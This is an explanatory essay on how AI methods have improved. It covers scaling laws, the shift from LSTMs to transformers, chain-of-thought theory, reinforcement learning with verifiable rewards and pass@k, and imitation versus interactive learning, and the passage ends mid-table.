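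The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan published a scaling law that favoured making models much larger and adding data slowly. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two approaches are almost equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one is 3.7 times as efficient at about 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest recent runs, the formula gives a gain of roughly a hundredfold. The correction did not involve a new kind of network, and it would have made little difference at the scale of Kaplan's experiments.

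The full breakdown below is for a training run of typical size for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could explain. The total of 3,360 is equivalent to about five years of compute growth.

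The lines were fitted to small models, so they may not hold at much larger scales. The largest LSTM had about 20 million weights, and Ho objects in a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the analysis extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho was writing about an earlier version, which put the total above 20,000 for training runs nearly eight times as large. The revised total is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. If the fitted lines still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a gap 25% smaller than measured lowers the total to 485, and a gap 25% larger raises it to about 36,000. The two big changes account for most of the total in both cases.

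The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers but published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have erred in the other direction by assigning a constant gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10²² FLOP, the other at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ greatly, but if either study is right about the growth, even less of the progress came from changes with a constant gain.

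### How fast methods improve, and compared with what

When a new method's advantage grows with compute, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but never changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of this developer's methods grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at a factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. Someone who saw only the 63% figure might wrongly conclude that the developer's researchers kept discovering better methods.

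Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress among recent models instead. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They then supposed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much a model gains from compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. A rise in b is a constant gain, a sideways shift of the line. A better scaling exponent would show up as a change in k.

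The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Depending on the family, this factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

Ho and colleagues say that k might have changed over time, but they did not have enough data to test this. The newest Llama family had the lowest k, at 0.12, whereas an improving exponent would make k higher in newer families. This is weak evidence because each family has only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the figure. Their study therefore neither supports nor rules out growing gains.

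Epoch AI's review collects other estimates, including one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last column below shows how many months of compute growth, at fivefold a year, would match each yearly gain.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | 8 |
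| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 13 |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 | 22 |

The two ranges are narrow because they leave out most of the uncertainty. Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation of noise in small experiments, and the range for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the 25% error in the exponent gap. In his review, Ho guesses that the true figure, including the training that follows the first pass over text, is around 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

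The switch from LSTMs can explain much of the progress up to 2023, but not a sixfold yearly gain among models that are nearly all transformers. Ho's main candidate for explaining that gain is better training data. Patel and Han tested this by training every combination of seven model recipes and seven public data sets dating from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. As with the ablations, the gains did not multiply. The newest recipe with the newest data comes out about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years), while multiplying the two separate gains would give 44.

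It isn't clear that data would matter as much in a large model. Patel and Han suspect that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. But Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. That improvement could have come from better data, but not from methods that help only when compute increases.

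### Many small gains

One objection to focusing on transformers is that most progress looks like many small improvements made over time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to compare agents with people, entrants train a model of about 124 million weights to a fixed loss on eight chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. No single idea dominated. The first 15-fold gain came from about 21 innovations, which changed almost every part of the model and its training.

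On average, each of those 21 innovations made training about 14% faster. If such a gain carried over to the largest models, it would equal about a month of compute growth. The average gain over all 77 records is under 5%, which would equal about ten days. If all progress came in steps of this size, new methods would still make tasks feasible, but no single method would make a task feasible much sooner, and the progress would be hard to distinguish from the effect of steady growth in compute.

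The contest also shows how such gains can run out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* dates the three-minute mark to January 2025, so the 15-fold gain took about eight months. The next fourteen months brought only a factor of about two. One reason, according to the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that much of the work consists of fitting the program to particular chips, which can't help further once the chips are fully used. Moving to a newer version of the programming library was enough to cut 9% off the time in one record. Such changes save time without reducing the number of operations, so they would not count as gains in the studies above.

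Training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. The same essay offers a guess at the causes: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the program to the machine. Its author admits to having no experience training language models, and other splits would fit the total equally well. But the split shows that a few factors, each below ten, can multiply into a very large change in price.

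The speedrun is weak evidence against growing gains, though, because it doesn't capture effects that depend on scale, as Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The model's size and the target loss are fixed, so the speedrun would measure a method with a better exponent only by its gain at that size. A method that was worse at that size but far better with a thousand times the compute would never set a record. METR likewise cautions that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

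### When problem size decides

Computer scientists faced the same issue long before language models. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, compared progress in families of algorithms outside AI with progress in hardware. Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more depended on the size of the problem.

The advantage of a better method can grow with the size of the problem. A firm that has to match n payments to n invoices could use a simple program that compares every payment with every invoice, which takes n² comparisons. A better program sorts both lists and then reads down them together, which takes about 2n × log₂(n) comparisons. With 1,000 of each, the better program does about 50 times less work, so a computer 1,000 times faster would help the firm more. With a billion of each, the better program does about 17 million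 times less work, so it helps far more than the faster computer would.

At a billion comparisons a second, even the simple program finishes the smaller job in a thousandth of a second, so nobody would notice the improvement. The larger job takes the simple program 32 years and the better one about a minute. The gain is finite, and the formula for years saved still applies. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the simple program would need 24 doublings to finish the larger job in a minute, so the better program makes the job feasible about 48 years earlier.

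## Step-by-step reasoning as a change of method

The better invoice program only saves time, because the simple one would eventually finish the same job. The difference between methods is greater for some language model tasks. A transformer that has to answer at once probably can't do these tasks for long inputs, however wide it is, but the same kind of transformer can do them if it first writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. At first, users got this by asking for it in the prompt. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed with their own "reasoning models".

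### Why the number of layers limits an answer

A transformer processes its input in layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, using the results of the layer below, and the last layer picks the next token. If a model has 80 layers, the calculations behind a single token can form a chain at most 80 layers long, however long the input is. A wider model does more calculations in parallel but does not lengthen this chain.

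For many tasks this is enough. The order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, so a model can combine many of them at once. Shuffling five objects is harder because the order of the moves does matter. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then moving the last to the front gives EBACD, but making the same moves in reverse order gives AEBCD. The obvious way to find the result of a thousand such moves is to make them one by one, which takes a thousand steps that each depend on the one before.

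A model can do this by writing down the arrangement after each instruction. This text becomes part of its input, so the next pass starts again at the first layer and only has to apply one more instruction. The length of the text then determines how many dependent steps the model can take.

A network could, however, take a shortcut. It could merge instructions 1 and 2 into a single shuffle while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, and then keep merging the results in pairs until one is left. A thousand instructions take ten rounds of merging, and two thousand take eleven. A model with enough layers could therefore handle a list of any particular length without writing out any steps, so adding scale would work here if it meant adding layers. The limit applies when the number of layers stays fixed as the lists get longer.

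### What the theorems prove

Researchers prove such limits by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. In the class TC⁰, circuit depth stays fixed as the input grows, although the number of gates may grow as a power of the input length. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when merging shuffles in pairs. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, composing these permutations is one of those problems.

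In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing a given number of steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most, problems in TC⁰ | Compose five-object permutations, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with memory of about log n | Decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links, if another standard conjecture holds |
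| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which includes composing the permutations | Problems that need much more than n² time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Everything harder |

The limits hold for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. To prove what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, a rule that a token can't attend to itself, and a slightly more flexible version of layer normalisation, the step that keeps signals in a steady range. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

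Later work removed the need for the unproven conjecture for one kind of transformer. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider models that store every number with a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. Without written steps, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰. Composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC⁰, so a fixed-depth model of this kind can't compose long lists of them, even if its width grows as a power of the list length. For models with greater precision, Li and colleagues still need the conjecture.

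They also prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing T steps, each giving the output of one gate. But their proof allows a different network for each input length. And it shows only that suitable weights exist. A developer would still have to find them by training.

Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the permutation task. Some models wrote out the intermediate arrangements. To test whether the benefit comes only from more information during training, others received the same arrangements as extra training targets but couldn't read them back. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the models that wrote out the steps did the task well. On another serial task, squaring a number repeatedly, one layer was enough when the model could write out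 its steps.

The theory also explains an earlier finding that Li and colleagues mention. Models told to replace the working with a row of dots of the same length did no better than models that answered directly. Writing dots uses extra passes but doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

Writing out steps needs no extra training compute, so it is a change of method in the sense used here. However, each answer uses more compute, since writing out a thousand arrangements requires at least a thousand passes through the model. The theorems also don't imply that an existing model will write useful steps on a hard problem, an ability that reinforcement learning aims to improve.

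### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The training loop is short. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, each round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a problem with an answer that a computer can check.
2. The model writes several attempts, often 8 or 16, each with its own reasoning.
3. The checker gives 1 to each attempt that is right and 0 to the rest.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failures less likely.

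Then it moves to another problem. The checker usually evaluates only the final answer, so the model can reason in whatever way leads to right answers.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all attempts on the same problem and dividing by their standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, a failure that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls exploration inefficiency.

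The loop therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 8% of the time. If it succeeds once in 100,000, that falls to 0.008%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise identifies finding rare successes as the main difficulty when a computer does the checking.

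### New abilities or more reliable ones

This dependence on earlier successes raises the question of whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, put it to the test by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

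pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. A user who samples one answer sees a large improvement, although the trained model can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their comparisons. They tested trained and untrained versions of open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons on coding and on problems that include images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a training run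 of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With that many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On one benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing can't explain the coding results either, since a program has to pass all its tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current training of this kind can achieve. But distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

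In the preprint *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026), an individual researcher, asks the same question about models that already wrote long chains of thought before the training. Yang compared 20 released models with their starting points on physics and mathematics, using eight attempts per problem, and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token budget, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong all eight times. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. When token budgets were tight, most of the change came from finishing, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens.

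Even those 2.1 points may be an overestimate. Yang took 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. On another 22, the trained model no longer did better when Yang ran it again. On 9, the two models' answers differed only in form, and on the remaining 3 they differed in the physics. All the models were small or medium-sized, with up to 32 billion weights, and had learned from stronger models before the reinforcement learning began.

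*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments that suggest how a small change to a model can improve its accuracy so much. The training mostly affects a few tokens where the model chooses between lines of reasoning, and inserting the trained model's choices at those points gives the untrained model most of the improvement.

### Tasks the starting model never solved

Other experiments start from tasks on which the model fails every time. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles based on an old computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues wrote a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In one family, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved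 none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

As expected, ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The finished model solved all the test problems.

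This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model past a threshold that repeated attempts don't reach. The model, its size and the problems stayed the same, and the improvement came from partial credit. The result may not extend to the many tasks that have no measure of partial success. In a separate set of tests, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

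In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and found that it learned early on to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Most of the training went into problems the model could already solve, which made its answers less varied without enabling it to solve more. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and penalised those failures, pass@256 rose above the starting model's.

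A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solvable problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve on rare attempts. Chance alone, however, wouldn't explain why the choice of training problems changed the total.

The largest difference at 256 attempts is in writing program specifications, rather than in a maths contest. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to turn descriptions of programs into precise specifications. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that it hadn't solved before the training and failed on one that it had. The gap was 13.0 points at 128 attempts and 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have narrowed it further.

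For models that use tools, the gain was small. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training raised the number of problems solvable within 64 attempts from 243 to 251 out of 300. Of the pure mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, three became solvable and three others no longer were. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the model's limit, so the gain may come partly from the teacher, as it does in distillation.

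### What the training is worth in attempts

For forecasting, it helps to ask how many attempts the untrained model would need to match one attempt by the trained model. The results from Chen and colleagues allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | Before training, one attempt | Before training, two attempts | After GRPO, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
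| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% |

On these tests, the training helped about as much as a second attempt would have, if something could pick out the right answer. On the specification task in *AuXSpec*, the trained model solved 88.2% in 8 attempts, more than the starting model solved in 256, so the training helped more than a 32-fold increase in attempts. On the robot puzzles, nobody found a number of attempts that would have matched the training.

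Each extra attempt costs the bookkeeping firm $200, mostly for checking. If an untrained model produced one good set of accounts in 256 attempts, the firm would pay about $51,000 for it. If training raised the success rate to 90%, the firm would pay about $222. The task would become feasible even if the training had taught the model nothing new. So the results of Yue and colleagues weaken the claim that this training creates abilities, but the training could still make many tasks feasible.

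### The size of the jump in 2024

Reasoning models combined written steps with the new training, so one might expect their arrival to produce a break in broad measures of capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview at 135.9 in September, a rise of 5.9 points. The finished version of o1 reached 142.3 in December.

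Converting this into years of earlier progress requires a trend. Epoch gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023, so the frontier had risen only 3.4 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch fitted a longer series and found that progress became about 90% faster from April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. That implies about 8 points a year before. Subtracting the time that passed, the jumps come out as follows:

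| Trend used | Points a year | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| Epoch's trend after April 2024 | 15 | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |

The middle row is probably the best guide, and it gives a jump of six months to a year. The top row depends on just two models and starts from GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead for its time. The bottom row isn't a fair baseline because the reasoning models helped to set that trend. Even 3.2 years is well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. An average over many benchmarks can hide larger jumps on particular kinds of task, such as contest mathematics, and small changes in how Epoch fits the index would shift all these figures.

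Epoch notes that the faster pace roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing is loose, since the fitted change comes five months before o1-preview. The index kept rising at the faster rate, whereas a single improvement would have raised it once and then left it growing at the old rate. That would make sense if developers had found a method and then spent a couple of years putting more compute into it.

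### The cost of going further

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this growth in compute couldn't last. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. In one chart, using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. To match the gain from a given increase in answering compute, reinforcement learning therefore had to grow by the square of that factor, or 10,000-fold for the rise from 20% to 80%. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 was consistent with this.

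He then compared both with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He cited estimates that 100 times more compute for pre-training, about the increase from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same gain as 1,000 times more compute for answering. By the squaring rule, that gain would take a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. The table applies Ord's rule, counting pre-training as 1 unit of compute.

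| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Equivalent increase in answering compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold | 3-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold | 3-fold |

The benefit is the same in every row, but the compute required rises steeply once reinforcement learning uses as much as pre-training. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought that other leading developers were close behind, with perhaps one tenfold increase in reinforcement learning left that would add little to total training compute. After that, he expected most gains from compute to come from longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every answer.

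The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the problem. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them on a fixed budget. Counting all attempts, Epoch reports 5 solved. Extra compute seems to have more than doubled the number of solutions, each of which is new mathematics, but 63 problems remained. Because the two counts come from different conditions, they don't show how much compute the next solution needs. Nobody can tell whether the remaining problems require more compute or a different method.

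Ord's argument rests on a few charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the charts for o1. Later models don't yet show the slowdown. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is no slower than before. These scores don't refute Ord's argument, because he later said he expected "appreciable slowing" only from 2027, and developers don't publish how much of their compute goes into reinforcement learning.

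His estimate also assumes that the training method stays the same. Chen and colleagues used their findings to design a version of GRPO that concentrates on unsolved problems. With the same number of training steps as ordinary GRPO, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 63.3%, though the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems. If such gains carry over to large models, developers could keep improving them with less extra compute than Ord's rule implies.

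## Why learning from interaction can succeed where a fixed dataset fails

Reasoning models learn partly from their own attempts, which a checker grades, whereas in pre-training a model learns from existing text. Where the examples come from can matter more than the amount of compute.

### Two ways of learning

Learning from a fixed dataset, also called offline or batch learning, has three steps:

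1. Someone decides which situations to record, and records what people or machines did in them and what happened next.
2. The learner trains on the records for as long as the developer likes.
3. The developer releases the result.

Learning from interaction is a loop:

1. The learner acts.
2. The environment, such as a customer, a piece of software or a checker, returns a result.
3. The learner updates.
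4. The learner acts again, and its earlier results now influence what it tries.

Suppose a firm trains a system on ten years of its accountant's records, and the accountant always chased late payments by email. Phoning might bring the money in sooner, or it might drive customers away. The records would be identical in both cases, so a system trained only on them would give the same advice in both, and in one case the advice would be wrong. More compute would help the system find patterns in the records, but nothing in them distinguishes the two cases. A larger model might have learned from other data that phoning usually works, but that may not apply to this firm's customers. A few dozen phone calls would probably show which effect phoning has on them.

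### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simplest way to use recorded behaviour is to train a program to predict what an expert did in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such a program's errors can compound. This happens because the records cover only the situations the expert got into. If an accountant never posted a payment twice, the records contain no example of reversing a duplicate. A program that posts a payment twice then faces a ledger unlike any in its training data, and may get every later step wrong.

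Let ε be the copy's error rate per step in situations the expert encounters, T the number of steps, and 1 the maximum loss per step. The copy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and a mistake can raise the loss on up to T steps. The extra loss is therefore at most T²ε.

A second paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

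1. Train a program on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the program do the task and get into situations of its own making.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

If the program's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the cost is simply the number of wrong steps, u is at most 1. With ε = 0.01, the average number of wrong steps is:

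| Steps in the task | Copying, upper bound | Copying, if every step after a mistake is wrong | With corrections, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

The bound on copying guarantees nothing for 100 steps, since it allows every step to be wrong. The third column shows a more realistic bad case. A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite would give about 29 wrong steps.

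The improvement depends on several conditions. An expert has to be available to answer questions about each new situation, over a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T. Mistakes also have to be repairable. A bookkeeper can reverse a duplicate payment, but perhaps not a payment to a fraudster. If nobody can repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally don't have. The two error rates also refer to different situations, and a rate of 1% may be harder to reach when the program has to handle the results of its own mistakes as well.

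At equal error rates, each program would complete all 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, as in the earlier table of long chains. Corrections therefore don't help when a single mistake ruins the result, but they can make a task feasible when a program can repair its mistakes and still finish.

### When copying does nearly as well

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found copying less disadvantaged under assumptions closer to the way developers train large models. Their proof counts whole runs of the task instead of single steps. Suppose a copy departs from the expert at some point in a share P of runs. Even if every departure ruins the run, the average loss is at most P times the value of a run. They prove that P falls as the number of demonstrations grows, whatever the length of the task, which gives

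loss ≤ 8R × ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest total reward for a run, M the number of candidate programs that training chooses among, n the number of demonstrations, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates and δ at 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations keep the loss below 1% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. The older bound would require demonstrations in proportion to the number of steps. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the loss grows with T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this for every set of candidates.

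They assume that the learner uses the same program at every step, as a language model does, and that training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length, even with interaction.

The least realistic assumption is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. When a small model copies a much larger one, probably none does, and the bound can then depend on the length of the task again. In the experiments, copies of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did about as well on long runs as on short ones. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the copies did worse on them.

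Foster and colleagues also describe cases where interaction still has a large advantage. One is like the case of an accountant who has known the firm's account codes for years and never opens the page that lists them. A learner that imitates the accountant wouldn't open it either, even with DAgger, but a learner that explores could find the page and learn every code at once. Foster and colleagues call their mathematical version "somewhat contrived".

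### A refund behind twenty menus

Without an expert to copy, a learner has to find out for itself what works, and here the gap can be far larger. Suppose a program has to get a refund through a supplier's automated phone line with 20 menus. Each menu offers two options, one that leads to the next menu and one that ends the call. If the program plans the whole call in advance, it has to choose from about a million plans (2²⁰), only one of which leads to the refund.

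A program that learns after each call needs at most 21 calls. Every failed call shows which option was wrong at one menu, so the next call gets at least one menu further. A list of calls fixed in advance needs 524,288 (2¹⁹) entries to guarantee that one reaches the last menu. With ten more menus, the list grows to 537 million calls, while the interactive program needs at most 31. If only a thousand calls were recorded and none reached the fifteenth menu, no amount of computation on the recordings will show which option is right there.

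Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. For a task with S possible situations, A actions in each and H steps, even the best data-collection rule chosen in advance needs a number of runs that grows as A raised to the smaller of S − 1 and H. Learning from a fixed dataset remains practical if either S or H is small. The disadvantage also disappears if the person collecting the data can start in any situation; for example, a caller who could dial straight into any menu would need only 20 calls.

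The offline learner has even more help in an earlier theorem from Zanette (2020), *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Whoever selects the data knows every form the problem could take, but not which one is real. The dataset shows the exact outcome of every action selected, as if someone had tried it infinitely often. The theorem also assumes that the value of each action under the best strategy is a weighted sum of known features. The task has no fixed end, and each step's reward counts for slightly less than the previous step's.

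In Zanette's construction, a reward may or may not lie in one tiny region of the possible actions. Actions outside that region produce the same data whether or not the reward is there, but they do give clues to where the region is. An interactive learner can use those clues to find the region and then try one action there. An offline learner can't, because its actions were all chosen before any data was collected. With 22 features and a discount of 1% per step, Zanette's bound is more than 270 billion actions for the fixed dataset, compared with 22 for the interactive learner.

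The interactive learner could also choose its first 21 actions in advance. Its whole advantage comes from choosing the last action after seeing the earlier results.

Both theorems are about worst cases. Zanette's gap disappears if the task has a fixed number of steps and the data show exact outcomes, and the refund problem could be solved with a single recording of a successful call, which the program could copy. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising results in this field almost always come from data collected by a slightly noisy version of a nearly optimal strategy. Offline learning therefore looks best where somebody already knows how to do the task. They also prove that starting from a strategy that earns almost as much as the best one doesn't generally help. In the phone example, a recording of a call that won 95% of the refund by another route might give no clue to the route that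 wins all of it.

### How much interaction helps language models

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the difference on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the answers. In the other versions, they replaced that model with the latest trained one at regular intervals. They also ran GRPO, described in the previous section, fully online. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and win rates on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to general requests.

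| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new writer every 100 updates | 58.9% | |
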